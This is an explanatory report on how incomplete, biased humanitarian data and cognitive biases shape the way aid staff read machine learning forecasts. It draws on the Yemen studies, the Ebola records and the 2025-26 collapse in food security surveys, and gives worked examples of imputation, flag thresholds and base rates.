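# How ambiguous data and cognitive bias affect the way humanitarian staff read machine learning predictions

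## Who uses predictive models in humanitarian work and what it means to read one correctly

Humanitarian organisations bring food, cash, shelter and medical care to people in wars, disasters and famines. They can seldom help everyone who needs it, so their staff, and the governments that fund them, must choose which countries, districts and households come first. In recent years some have begun to base part of that choice on machine learning models. These are computer programs that find patterns in past data, such as rainfall, food prices and reports of fighting, and apply them to new data to estimate current or future conditions.

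Someone then has to read the result and act on it. The data behind a prediction are often missing, late or contradictory because they come from places that are hard to reach. The reader is usually short of time, which encourages mental shortcuts. Researchers still know little about how these two problems combine. Few experiments have had humanitarian staff use a model, and much of the relevant evidence comes from laypeople, other professions, or aid workers who had no model.

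### Three levels of decision

*Bias and debiasing in data-driven crisis decision-making*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology (Paulus, 2023), describes three levels of decisions about aid. Government agencies at the donor level decide how much money goes to which crisis and which organisation. Headquarters staff then divide their organisation's money among its operations. Field staff decide which local partners, areas and groups of people get help.

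Data move up this chain, in the opposite direction to money. Field teams survey households and assess local conditions, and analysts turn their findings into reports, datasets and dashboards. The two most important documents are the Humanitarian Needs Overview, which brings together the evidence on who needs what, and the Humanitarian Response Plan, which sets out the resources required. Field staff plan deliveries from the same information that donors use to set budgets, so a flaw in a village survey can affect funding decisions made by people in a distant capital who have little chance of noticing it.

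Staff at different levels also want different things from data. Comes, Vybornova and Van de Walle studied the response to Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines and found that headquarters asked field staff for frequent, accurate reports they could not deliver, and that these requests interfered with their own planning. The evidence comes from humanitarian organisations but does not involve predictive models.

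### What staff see

Forecasts of displacement serve mainly the upper two levels. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) presents the output of Foresight, a model the organisation developed with IBM and with support from the Danish and Dutch foreign ministries. Foresight uses 148 indicators from 18 open data sources to forecast forced displacement one to three years ahead. Its forecasts cover whole countries, so they would be of little use to a camp manager. The Migration Data Portal's *Foresight* entry lists strategic planning within the organisation as one of their main purposes.

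The 2026 edition forecasts that conflict and persecution will newly displace 4.2 million people by the end of 2027. According to Arab News' *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2m by 2027, aid group warns* (2026), the projection used data available at the end of 2025 and leaves out people fleeing the current war in the Middle East. A donor official who took 4.2 million as the total to budget for would be misreading the forecast, even if it proved exactly right for the crises it covers.

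HungerMap Live, the hunger-tracking platform of the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP), serves all three levels. WFP released a new version in April 2026, with forecasts of food needs for 16 "hunger hotspots", and names donors among the intended users. In Somalia, 6 million people face crisis levels of food insecurity, and WFP can reach about one in ten of those in need. The platform helps field staff there decide which communities to help first and whether to send cash or specialised nutrition support. Steinberg (2026) reported in *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* that staff used it to identify urgent need in the district of Burhakaba. WFP then fed 48,000 people there and treated another 3,000 women and children for malnutrition or protected them against it.

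This is WFP's own account of a success, and it does not show what staff would have done without the map or how often the map has pointed them to the wrong place. Steinberg adds that the platform cannot replace assessment on the ground. The original version, launched in 2020, already used AI to estimate food insecurity in countries that lacked sufficient data. A figure on such a map may therefore be a survey result or a model's estimate, which deserve different degrees of trust.

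Other systems are at an earlier stage. The World Bank's *AI-Powered Refugee Forecasting* describes a model that uses more than 90 variables to predict refugee arrivals in Uganda four to six months ahead, early enough to build water points and classrooms. Its developers tested it on arrivals between 2014 and 2023. Some AI tools detect events rather than predict them. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes the UN-led Disha initiative, which detects movements of people from anonymised phone data and damage to buildings from satellite images.

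Many outputs are rankings or flags rather than numbers of people. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) lists risk indicators, damage classes and priority scores. Utkar writes for Omdena, a company that builds such tools, and draws on its deployments. One model in Bangladesh compared current rainfall with the conditions that preceded past floods and flagged districts where the risk was rising relative to the season. It did not predict flood depth, so a flag meant that staff should look at a district earlier, not that it would flood. A model may also score individual households or people, for example by estimating a family's poverty from its size and housing, so that staff can decide who qualifies for cash or food. If staff misread a score at this level, a particular family can lose its assistance.

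### Ambiguous data, biased data and biased judgement

Data are ambiguous when they can be read in more than one way because they are inaccurate, incomplete, late, poorly defined or contradictory. This happens even when no model is involved. Two mortality surveys in Darfur gave conflicting results, which *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* attributes to differences in the populations studied, in the recall periods (how far back respondents had to remember deaths) and possibly in the timing of the worst violence. In Ethiopia, routine health records and household surveys gave different figures for how many people had been immunised, and it took interviews with people who knew the system to understand why. Someone who feeds such figures into a model has to choose a reading first, and the person who later sees the prediction may never find out that a choice was made.

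Data bias is a systematic gap between a dataset and the reality it is meant to describe, and repeating the same measurement does not remove it. Paulus distinguishes it from random error. Random error occurs, for example, when a team weighs children on a scale that some of them jolt. Some readings are too high and others too low, but with more readings the average settles near the truth. Bias occurs if the scale is perfect but the team can only work in villages on the safe side of a front line, while the hungriest children live on the other side. A second round of weighing in the same villages will reproduce the error, and the larger sample may even make the wrong figure look more reliable.

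A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency of the reader's judgement to depart from what the evidence supports. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) illustrates one with two rules that a program might extract from a film database. One rule predicts good ratings for English-language films of 2006, and is right 80% of the time on a sizeable share of the data. The other is about a single director's films of that year, and is right 90% of the time but rests on a tenth as much evidence. People tend to give too much weight to the percentage and too little to the number of cases behind it. In earlier experiments, even psychologists who knew statistics did this. An aid worker comparing a 90% risk figure from a handful of villages with an 80% figure from several hundred could easily make the same mistake.

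Researchers disagree about whether such tendencies are defects. Kliegr and colleagues note that most see biases as faulty by-products of mental processes that otherwise work. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that rules of thumb work well in the settings they suit and lead to errors when people use them elsewhere. When a humanitarian coordinator has an hour to decide and no prospect of better data, following a rule of thumb may work as well as trying to weigh everything.

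Data bias and cognitive bias need different remedies, although correcting either is commonly called "debiasing". Training analysts to think more carefully does not add missing villages to the dataset, and analysts can still cling to last month's opinion when the survey is complete. Even a level-headed analyst will misread the prediction if the screen doesn't show that the worst-hit district sent no data.

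Interpretability is the degree to which a given user can understand what a model's output means and what it is based on, so it varies from one user to another. An analyst at headquarters may know exactly what a model left out, while a field officer sees only a coloured district on the screen.

Kliegr and colleagues found no generally accepted measure of interpretability. Some studies had used the model's size, on the assumption that short rules are easier to understand than long ones, but critics pointed out that a rule's length has no bearing on its meaning. Kliegr and colleagues preferred plausibility, or how believable a rule seems to the reader, and wanted this to match how well the data support the rule. They conceded that people can find a rule plausible and misunderstand it completely. This is a serious weakness for aid work, because a forecast that fits what people already believe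 will seem plausible to them whether or not they understand it.

### A question posed in 2019

Three researchers at Delft University of Technology connected these topics in a 2019 research proposal that used Yemen as its example. Emergency food assistance there had received more donor money than any other kind of aid but still fell short, so organisations had to prioritise some areas and groups. Ideally, a model would combine population data, food security indicators and information about the changing conflict to predict how many rations people would need, where and when. But the data were poor, and the researchers expected stress and lack of time to affect how staff decided whether to carry out a needs assessment, which data to trust and how to act on the prediction. The researchers set out four questions.

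1. What is a suitable measure of the interpretability of machine learning models in humanitarian decisions?
2. Which characteristics of ambiguous data influence that interpretability?
3. Which cognitive biases influence it?
4. Which interventions strengthen the helpful effects and reduce the harmful ones?

The researchers wanted separate answers for donors, headquarters and field offices because their staff differ in training and goals. The same gap in the data may also matter more to one group than another. During search and rescue, people may prefer a fast, incomplete answer to an accurate one that arrives too late. The fourth question mentions helpful effects because the researchers accepted that some mental shortcuts are useful.

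The proposal contains no experiment. It states that cognitive biases in humanitarian emergencies had so far only been hypothesised, and that there was no known study of how such biases and ambiguous data affect the way people read models in this field. In related research, Kliegr and colleagues examined twenty cognitive biases that might distort how people read rules learned from data, but none of the psychological studies they reviewed focused on machine learning. They knew of a few early experiments by machine learning researchers, including some of their own. One of these measured how long people took to respond as the number of conditions in a rule grew. But they mostly took results from other tasks and argued, from their own experience with machine learning, that the same thing would happen when people read a model. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, and they said that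 experiments had to follow.

Paulus, who wrote the proposal with two others, pursued the subject in a 2023 dissertation. It draws on 25 interviews and 47 documents about Yemen, online experiments with 471 people ranging from laypeople to crisis experts, a workshop with 22 experienced analysts and decision-makers, and another online experiment with 606 people, most of them North Americans with little or no humanitarian experience. The participants worked with datasets, reports and fictional scenarios rather than the predictions of a machine learning model. The dissertation therefore contributes a good deal to the second half of the problem, how people handle flawed information in a crisis, but little to the measurement of interpretability.

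### Correct reading as appropriate reliance

One way around the missing measure is to look at what people do with a model's outputs instead of asking whether they understand them. On this view, a team reads a model correctly when it follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Utkar observes that teams without clear information about a model's confidence and limits may rely on it too heavily or disregard it altogether. Following an automated system when it is wrong is known as automation bias.

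A team can fail by rejecting a right output or by following a wrong one, so describing its performance takes two rates. The first is how often it follows right outputs, ideally 100%, and the second is how often it follows wrong outputs, ideally 0%. In an invented example, a model answers yes or no to whether each of 100 districts needs emergency food, and 80 of its answers are right. Two teams see the same answers. Because there are only two options, a team that overrides a wrong answer always ends up with the correct one.

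| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 60 (75%) |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 14 (70%) | 4 (20%) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 6 | 16 |
| Right outputs discarded | 4 | 20 |
| Districts judged correctly | 82 | 76 |

A team improves on its model only if it corrects more wrong outputs than it discards right ones. Team B is more critical than Team A in the sense that it catches 16 of the model's 20 mistakes, against 6 for Team A, but it also rejects 20 correct answers. Team B finishes with 76 districts right and Team A with 82, while accepting every output would have given 80.

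The rate at which a team agrees with the model doesn't show any of this. Team A follows 90 of the 100 outputs. A team that overrode ten outputs at random would also follow 90, but on average it would keep 72 right outputs and 18 wrong ones and correct 2 mistakes. It would end with 74 districts right, eight fewer than Team A.

Which team does better also depends on how often the model is right. A team's share of correct judgements is p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w), where p is the share of outputs that are right, r is the rate at which the team follows right outputs, and w is the rate at which it follows wrong ones. With the rates in the table, the two teams do equally well when the model is right on about 71 districts in 100. If the model is right on only 60, Team B would get 77 districts right and Team A 69. Team B's suspicion would suit a model trained on poor data, but staff often do not know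 whether their model was.

The count of correct districts treats all errors as equal, which aid workers would rightly question. Suppose the model's 20 mistakes are all hungry districts it failed to flag, and the correct outputs the teams reject are all for districts that need no help. Team A then misses 14 hungry districts and sends food needlessly to 4, while Team B misses 4 and sends food needlessly to 20. If missing a hungry district does more than 1.6 times the harm of a needless delivery, Team B has made the better decisions. But where food is as short as it is in Somalia, a needless delivery also takes rations from someone else, so its harm is not small.

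Both rates can be calculated only if someone can find out which outputs were right. Researchers running an experiment know this because they chose the cases, but staff in the field may never find out. If a model predicts hunger in a district, WFP sends food and malnutrition does not rise, the forecast may have been wrong or the food may have worked, and no one can tell which from the district's figures alone.

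## How humanitarian data become incomplete and ambiguous

Staff can check a prediction only against later data from the same place, and those data also have weaknesses. Many begin as answers that a survey worker, called an enumerator, collects at people's homes. Several people handle each figure before it reaches a donor's table of needs, and any of them can lose, delay, redefine or distort it.

*Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how humanitarian data become incomplete and ambiguous, based on Yemen. The researchers interviewed 20 people from aid organisations and five from donor agencies, and examined 47 reports and datasets. The Yemen material in Paulus's dissertation comes from this study, which involved no predictive models. The interviewer asked about "challenges" and "data issues"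 and never mentioned bias, to avoid steering the answers. The researchers used only English, which left out staff who work in Arabic.

### From the doorstep to the donor

An organisation needs a permit from the authorities to run a hunger survey in northern Yemen. The authorities also review the questionnaire and can remove questions. The survey team may leave out villages that it cannot reach or considers too dangerous. An official may listen to the interviews. Authorities tried to place their own people in survey teams, and the presence of these people reportedly affected what families said. Many families had also answered such surveys several times a year and knew which answers were likely to bring aid.

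Enumerators often had to write answers on paper because the authorities did not allow electronic data collection. Overworked staff then typed them in, name by name, and made mistakes that only someone who knew the area would notice. Staff in districts without a mobile network had trouble sending their results.

Differences in definition matter when analysts combine figures from several organisations. In Yemen, organisations used different names for the same schools, and the researchers found contradictory household sizes in the 2018 Humanitarian Needs Overview. Household size affects estimates of how many people are hungry, since 10,000 hungry households are 60,000 people if each household has six members and 70,000 if each has seven.

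Managers can change the figures again before donors see them. One interviewee with 20 years' experience spent six months on data that colleagues reworked 17 times because donors or agency leaders disliked the results. The interviewee described their attitude as "we want this number rather than this number".

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Repeated measurement reduces random error but does not reduce bias. In an invented country, 30% of households live in the south, where 40% of them are hungry, and 70% live in the north, where 60% are hungry, so the national rate is 54%. A team that can work only in the south and interviews 400 households at random will get about 40%, give or take five percentage points. With 10,000 interviews, the margin shrinks to about one point, but the estimate is still about 14 points below the national rate.

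Paulus and colleagues class typing mistakes, late reports and conflicting definitions as non-systematic. That is reasonable for typing mistakes, which can make a figure too high or too low, but less convincing for the other two. If reports arrive late mainly from districts under fire, a table compiled on any given day will understate the damage. An organisation that assumes seven people per household when the true average is six will overcount every time. Paulus and colleagues also list network outages as a cause of sampling bias, because less affected areas then send more data. It would be better to class errors by whether they tend in one direction, whatever caused them.

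### Four biases in the Yemen data

**Political bias** favours those who hold power in the conflict. In June 2019 WFP stopped emergency food deliveries to hundreds of thousands of people in parts of Yemen. It accused one of the warring parties of adding its own supporters to the lists of people entitled to food. The false entries diverted aid, and other people lost their rations when WFP stopped deliveries.

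**Accessibility bias** occurs when data omit places that survey teams cannot enter. The main source on hunger in Yemen is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale that expert groups use to grade hunger in an area. According to one interviewee, that year's IPC assessment covered only the southern governorates, home to about 30% of the population. An IPC map in the study has blank areas where Yemen is most densely populated. Most of these are in the north, in territory that the Houthi movement controlled or the warring parties were fighting over.

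**Topical bias** hides problems that people cannot or will not talk about. According to one document, there were 1,675 verified cases of children recruited by armed groups, and the real number was undoubtedly much higher. Families avoided the subject, and authorities got questions about it removed. Topical bias can also make a well-documented problem look larger than others. One interviewee thought that Yemen's "obsession with food insecurity" partly reflected the resources of the organisation that ran the surveys, and doubted that hunger was the biggest issue.

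**Sampling bias** arises when the people interviewed do not resemble the population. An assessment in Lahj governorate described its sample of 53 as random, but 87% of respondents were men because local custom made it hard to interview women.

These categories overlap. The study treats the missing northern IPC data as accessibility bias, but the interviewee who described them blamed political powers, and the study also cites this interviewee under political bias. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because a ceasefire would make the roads safer but would not oblige the authorities to issue permits. Political control affected more than access. Anticipation Hub's *Information and evidence in Yemen* (2022) describes rival governments in Aden and Sana'a that controlled hunger data, limited or prohibited routine checks and did not let the data leave the country.

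### How funding repeats the gaps

Interviewees also described a cycle in which gaps in the data lead to funding decisions that preserve those gaps. For example, the cycle works as follows for sexual violence.

1. Field organisations record few cases, because authorities remove the questions and many people regard the subject as taboo.
2. Headquarters staff use these records to brief donors, who therefore see little evidence of a problem.
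3. Donors want evidence before they pay and cannot check conditions in the field themselves. They fund needs that are better documented, and they pay for more data on their own priorities.
4. Organisations then lack the money for shelters and psychological support, which they need in place before they can collect data on sexual violence. The next round of data again contains few cases, and the donors remain unconvinced.

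Staff at all three levels of the aid system reported parts of this cycle. But the researchers did not follow a particular budget from year to year, so they could not measure how strong the effect is. They present the cycle as a set of propositions for others to test.

Whether such a gap grows or persists depends on how donors use the evidence. Suppose two problems each affect 10,000 people, and each enumerator can document 100 cases a year. Sixty enumerators work on the first problem and 20 on the second, so they document 6,000 cases and 2,000. If donors divide next year's enumerators in proportion to these figures, the split stays at 60 and 20, and the first problem continues to look three times as large as the second, but the gap does not grow. If donors fund only problems with at least 3,000 documented cases, the second problem disappears from the data within a year. The interviewees described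 donors as reluctant to fund issues that lacked evidence, which is closer to the second rule.

The cycle could also affect predictive models. Haas, a researcher on data protection in humanitarian action, warned that if data cluster where donors and the media have long been active, a model may learn to associate urgency with visibility instead of need.

### How much was missing in the Ebola records

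Records from the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone give an idea of how much data can be missing, which the Yemen study does not measure, although it describes types of gap. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, downloaded the records from a public platform to prepare an experiment with crisis practitioners. In the data on health facilities and their capacity, up to 60% of the values were missing, and bed numbers were incomplete for 58% of the entries. Some of the recorded values were unclear or ambiguous.

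An empty cell in a column of bed numbers can mean that the facility has no beds, that nobody counted them or that the facility has closed. Suppose a list of 100 facilities gives bed numbers for only 42, which have 840 beds between them, or 20 each. An analyst who reads the blanks as zeros will report 840 beds, while one who assumes the other facilities are similar will report 2,000. A health ministry deciding where to put new treatment centres would draw very different conclusions from the two totals.

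Infection records listed cases as confirmed or probable. The cases came from two sources, a patient database and situation reports. Anyone adding them up had to decide whether to include the probable cases and whether some patients might have been counted in both sources.

The researchers also compared two maps of Sierra Leone and found that officially reported cases matched the areas with mobile phone coverage. They took this as a clear sign that poor coverage had hampered reporting. They may well be right, but phone companies build masts where many people live, and a disease that passes from person to person also spreads there. The maps would therefore look somewhat similar even if every case had been recorded.

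### The loss of food security data in 2025–26

Data on hunger have recently become scarcer. WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publish a yearly count of people who face acute food insecurity, meaning a lack of food severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods. Of the 65 countries and territories selected for FAO and WFP's *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026), 18 had no usable figures for 2025. The 47 that did were the fewest in ten years.

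In eight of the 18, including Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Cuba, the gap covered the whole country. In the other ten, such as Türkiye, Iran and Peru, it covered displaced people. Some gaps remained even though estimates existed, because those estimates did not meet the technical requirements, one of which is that an estimate must be based on consensus.

The gaps changed the global total.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
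|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories covered | 53 | 47 |
| Population analysed | about 1.3 billion | about 1.16 billion |
| People facing high levels of acute food insecurity | 296 million | 266 million |
| Share of the population analysed | 22.7% | 22.9% |

In the UNHCR press release *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026), the partners warned that the fall of 30 million in the total number of hungry people largely reflected missing data. Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, the Republic of the Congo and displaced people in Algeria and Ecuador had accounted for more than 27 million of the total in 2024, but there were no new estimates for them. The share of people who are hungry is a safer guide than the total, but it can also change if the countries that drop out are hungrier or better fed than the rest.

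Other totals for the same year are higher, so a donor official could quote any of several figures in good faith. ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025* gives 318 million people in 68 countries, down from 343 million, and also attributes the fall mainly to reduced coverage. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* puts the total for all 65 countries at about 335 million, including about 44 million in countries without eligible data.

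Changes in method can also produce apparent trends. Uganda's figures used to come from FEWS NET, a famine early warning network funded by the US government. The switch to the IPC by itself added 3.3 million people to the count, according to the World Hunger Education Service's *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026). IPC data for the areas of Yemen under the Sana'a authorities became available again in 2025 after a two-year gap, but FAO and WFP advise against comparing them directly with the 2024 figures.

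### Why the data disappeared

FAO and WFP attribute gaps in the data mainly to difficulty in getting permission to collect or share data, lack of money, and the low priority given to data collection. Money ran short, for example, for surveys of refugees in Togo, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, of migrants in Peru, and of the population of the Republic of the Congo. FEWS NET could have filled some gaps, but it went offline in January 2025 when the US government paused foreign aid. The interruption lasted through June, so the World Bank's preliminary estimate for 2025 used only one of the network's three regular assessments that year.

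More often, agencies kept collecting data but collected less of it. WFP carried out 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before, and FAO's household interviews fell from about 170,000 to 118,000. *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, published by the Center for Global Development and co-written by WFP's director of food security analysis, Jean-Martin Bauer, describes how WFP saved money by reducing household survey rounds from two a year to one, using smaller samples and no longer monitoring some areas that it thought less vulnerable. If conditions worsen in one of those areas, there may be no survey to show it. In Sudan, parts of which were in famine, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place.

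The cuts also removed people who will be hard to replace. At the beginning of 2026, the UN's refugee and migration agencies reported cutting their data staff by around 40%. In some places, organisations disbanded networks of enumerators and local informants that had taken years to build. These details come from *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026), a yearly review by the Centre for Humanitarian Data at OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. The migration agency collected data across all of Somalia in 2024 but expected to cover only four or five locations there in 2026.

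The same review gives a milder picture of 2025 as a whole. Across 22 humanitarian operations, 68% of the data that the centre considers essential were available and up to date, compared with 74% a year earlier. The result for food security data improved by 14%, because West African countries published their figures on time after delays in 2024. However, the centre judges whether a dataset is up to date by its provider's own schedule. A provider that surveys households once a year instead of twice can change its schedule and still count as up to date, so the measure can miss some of the thinning that Bauer describes.

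Several of these sources include appeals for donors to fund more data collection, so they may not be impartial. They also repeat one another's figures. The World Bank quotes both the food crisis report and the OCHA review, which cites the article by Bauer. The interview counts are still specific enough to take seriously, and the decline seems to have continued. In March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could support the region's hunger assessment with primary data collection, according to preliminary reports cited by the World Bank.

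Opinions differ on how far technology can compensate for missing data. In 2022 the Anticipation Hub article recommended satellite data and predictive models to make up for the lack of primary data in Yemen. Bauer points to a WFP project with Google that forecasts households' food consumption 30 days ahead with 95% accuracy. But Bauer and a co-author argue in *When crises disappear from view* (International Food Policy Research Institute, October 2026) that such tools cannot replace data from the ground. The two positions are compatible as long as interviews continue, because developers need interview data to train a model and to check whether it is still accurate.

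### What a user can detect from the dataset

Someone who receives only a spreadsheet can find some of these problems but has no way to see others.

| What happened | What the dataset shows | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded a clinic's beds | An empty cell | A call to the clinic |
| Surveys became less frequent | Longer gaps between dates | Nothing else needed |
| The team interviewed few women | The imbalance, if there is a column for sex | Field notes |
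| The team left out dangerous villages | Nothing, if they were never on the list | A complete list of villages |
| Authorities struck out a question | No column for the topic | The original questionnaire |
| An official listened to the interviews | Ordinary-looking answers | The enumerators' account |
| Managers reworked the total | Only the final figure | Earlier versions |

Analysts can see that data are missing without being able to tell why. Suppose two of ten districts do not report how many people are hungry. The table will look the same whether a phone mast failed by chance or the two districts were too badly hit to send anything. In the second case, statisticians call the data "missing not at random", because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. An analyst cannot determine from the other eight figures which explanation is right. Filling the blanks with the average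 of the eight may give a figure close to the truth if the mast failed, but will badly underestimate hunger if the districts were too hard hit to report.

Users therefore need to know how the data were produced, but publishers often leave this out. The Yemen researchers learned most from the methods sections and footnotes of the documents they examined. After they set aside documents that they could not obtain or that were too general, 71 remained. The researchers had to exclude another 24 because these documents gave no information about data collection, analysis or management.

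## How data gaps change what a prediction means

An analyst can leave two cells blank in a table of ten districts, but someone building a predictive model often cannot, because many kinds of model accept only complete records. The developer has to drop the two districts or fill the cells with guesses, which then look the same as measurements. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, list the treatment of missing data among nine decisions that every modeller faces. People who read the forecast may never hear about these decisions.

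Most of the evidence on these decisions comes from developers who compared a model's forecasts with later figures. These comparisons don't measure how staff use the model.

### Filling the blanks

The simplest method, mean imputation, gives the two districts the average hunger rate of the other eight, say 20%. This makes the data look more precise than they are. Analysts judge the precision of an average by how many values there are and how much they vary, and adding two values equal to the average raises the count and lowers the variation. The standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, falls by about a fifth, although nobody has collected new data.

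Model-based imputation uses other information about the two districts. If food prices there are high and the rains have failed, and many people are hungry in reporting districts with the same problems, the estimate may be 32% instead of 20%. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (2026) applies one such method, Gaussian process models, to data from Nigeria and Chad. These models estimate a missing value from surveys close to it in place and time, and their margin of error grows as those surveys get farther away in either. But if the developer copies only the 32% into the table, the table won't show the margin of error.

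Multiple imputation keeps some of the uncertainty. The analyst fills the table several times, each time drawing the missing values at random from a plausible range, and repeats the whole calculation on every version. Suppose five versions give national hunger rates of 22%, 24%, 23%, 26% and 25%. The combined estimate is their average, 24%. Its variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

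T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance within one version, B is the variance between the results of the different versions, and m is the number of versions. If each version alone has a standard error of 2 percentage points, W is 4. The five results have a variance of 2.5, so T is 4 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7, and the standard error is about 2.6 points. An analyst who filled the table only once would have reported 2.

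Even 2.6 is too low if the data are missing not at random. In its usual form, multiple imputation assumes that a district with missing data resembles reporting districts with similar rainfall, prices and other indicators. If the two districts could not report because hunger was worse than those indicators suggest, all five versions will be too low, however closely they agree. The analyst can only try different assumptions, for example by adding 10 and then 20 points to the filled values and checking whether the same districts still rank first.

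Real systems often use simpler methods. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) forecast hunger from monthly data on 80 countries between 2007 and 2024. Where a district had no food prices, they used the national average. They filled remaining gaps with a straight line between the known prices on either side, which can erase a price spike within the gap. The filled-in values also depend on later prices, so in tests the models may have had some information from after the forecast date. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to be minor.

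A zero entered in place of a missing national figure for displaced people may only mean that nobody counted them. Other zeros come from the method of observation. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes how FEWS NET tried to track livestock in East Africa from satellite images. The satellites took their pictures at noon, when cattle shelter under trees, so analysts would have found no cattle.

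Some newer models can make predictions from incomplete records. Two that Machefer and colleagues tested did about as well on records with up to 20% of the inputs missing as other models did on complete records. Such a model can treat missing data as a sign of risk. If price data tended to disappear in districts that later went hungry, a missing price will raise the predicted risk. But this works only while data go missing for the same reasons as before. The records in this study end in May 2024, so they don't cover the funding cuts of 2025.

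### From a filled table to a flag

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match known outcomes as closely as possible. In hunger models, these outcomes are often phases that expert groups assign by judgement. Unless the developer gives less weight to values filled in for missing data, those values count as much as measured ones, and the finished model contains no record of which patterns are based on guesses.

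Training also tends to pull estimates towards the average, because an output near the middle avoids large errors when the inputs carry little information. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a model that estimates living standards around refugee settlements from satellite images. The model overestimated living standards in the poorest areas and underestimated them in better-off areas. Staff who used it to find the worst-off communities would see smaller differences between communities than really exist.

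A model can give two districts the same 62% chance of a food crisis even if one has complete, recent data and the other has mostly filled-in values. Developers can show some of the uncertainty in a prediction by retraining the model on different samples of the data and reporting how much the results vary. For HungerMap, WFP trained a model on data from more than 50 countries and repeated the training 100 times to calculate confidence intervals. The model estimates current food consumption where WFP has no continuous survey, and 56 countries use it, according to WFP slides. The intervals reflect how much an estimate depends on which available records were used in training. They do not account for the possibility that hunger follows different patterns in countries without surveys.

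*An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) describes Foresight, the Danish Refugee Council's displacement model, whose prediction intervals run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Even if these intervals are exactly right, half of all outcomes will fall outside them, which a reader used to 95% intervals would not expect. Nair and colleagues had too little data to check whether the intervals were right. They also projected late indicators forward from their past values, so some of the model's inputs were forecasts. In Myanmar, where data were sparse, they based "what if" scenarios on relationships found in a group of 25 countries.

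Finally, someone sets a threshold for flagging districts. If it is 50%, a district at 51% gets a flag and one at 49% does not, although the data could hardly distinguish them. A district at 99% gets the same flag as the one at 51%. Sorting forecasts into size classes has a similar effect. UNHCR's *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa* (2026) describes a model that divides 25 countries into grid cells and predicts whether up to 10, 11 to 500, or more than 500 people will flee each cell in a month. A flight of 501 people is in the same class as one of 50,000. UNHCR acknowledges that the classes discard information about size.

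The choice of threshold can also make a model look better in tests than it will be in use. For some of their results, Machefer and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for each country on the test data. They call these results retrospective because nobody could have known the best threshold in advance.

### When under-reporting reverses a ranking

In an invented example, a disease breaks out in two districts. District A reports 100 cases, about 80% of its total. District B reports 60, but the outbreak has overwhelmed most of its clinics, and only about 20% of its cases are recorded. B's data are missing not at random, because the outbreak's severity caused the gap. Dividing each district's reported cases by the share recorded gives an estimate of about 125 cases in A and 300 in B.

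| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 100 | 60 |
| Coverage | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated cases | 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 | 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300 |

Correcting the reported figures for coverage moves B ahead of A. The correction depends on a coverage estimate that may be rough, but the new ranking is fairly reliable because B stays ahead unless its coverage is above 48% (60 ÷ 125). The number of cases in B is much less certain, since 15% coverage would mean 400 cases and 25% would mean 240. A team deciding which district to visit first can use the table as it is, but a team ordering medicines needs to know the range of possible case numbers.

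A model trained on the reported figures would rank A first, and a test of its accuracy might not reveal the mistake. The tester would compare the forecast with B's next report, which would also omit most cases, so the two could match. Under-reporting can also reverse the apparent trend. If the true number of cases in B rises from 300 to 400 while the share reported falls from 20% to 10%, reported cases drop from 60 to 40, and the outbreak appears to be ending.

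### How often an alarm is right

The meaning of a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of districts that actually face a crisis. Suppose a warning model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of districts heading for a crisis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. The share of its alarms that are right is

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

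The table applies this to two countries with 100 districts each.

| | Country with 10 districts in crisis | Country with 30 districts in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Crises flagged | 8 | 24 |
| Crises missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 9 | 7 |
| Alarms that are right | 8 of 17 (47%) | 24 of 31 (77%) |
| Unflagged districts in crisis | 2 of 83 (2%) | 6 of 69 (9%) |

An officer who learned to trust alarms in the second country and then moved to the first would send more than half of the assessment teams to districts without a crisis. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring in the first country, where about one in 40 unflagged districts is in crisis, than in the second, where about one in 12 is.

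For very rare events, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Movements of more than 500 people make up less than 0.3% of UNHCR's records. At a base rate of 0.3%, a model with the sensitivity and specificity shown in the table would be right in only about one in 40 alarms.

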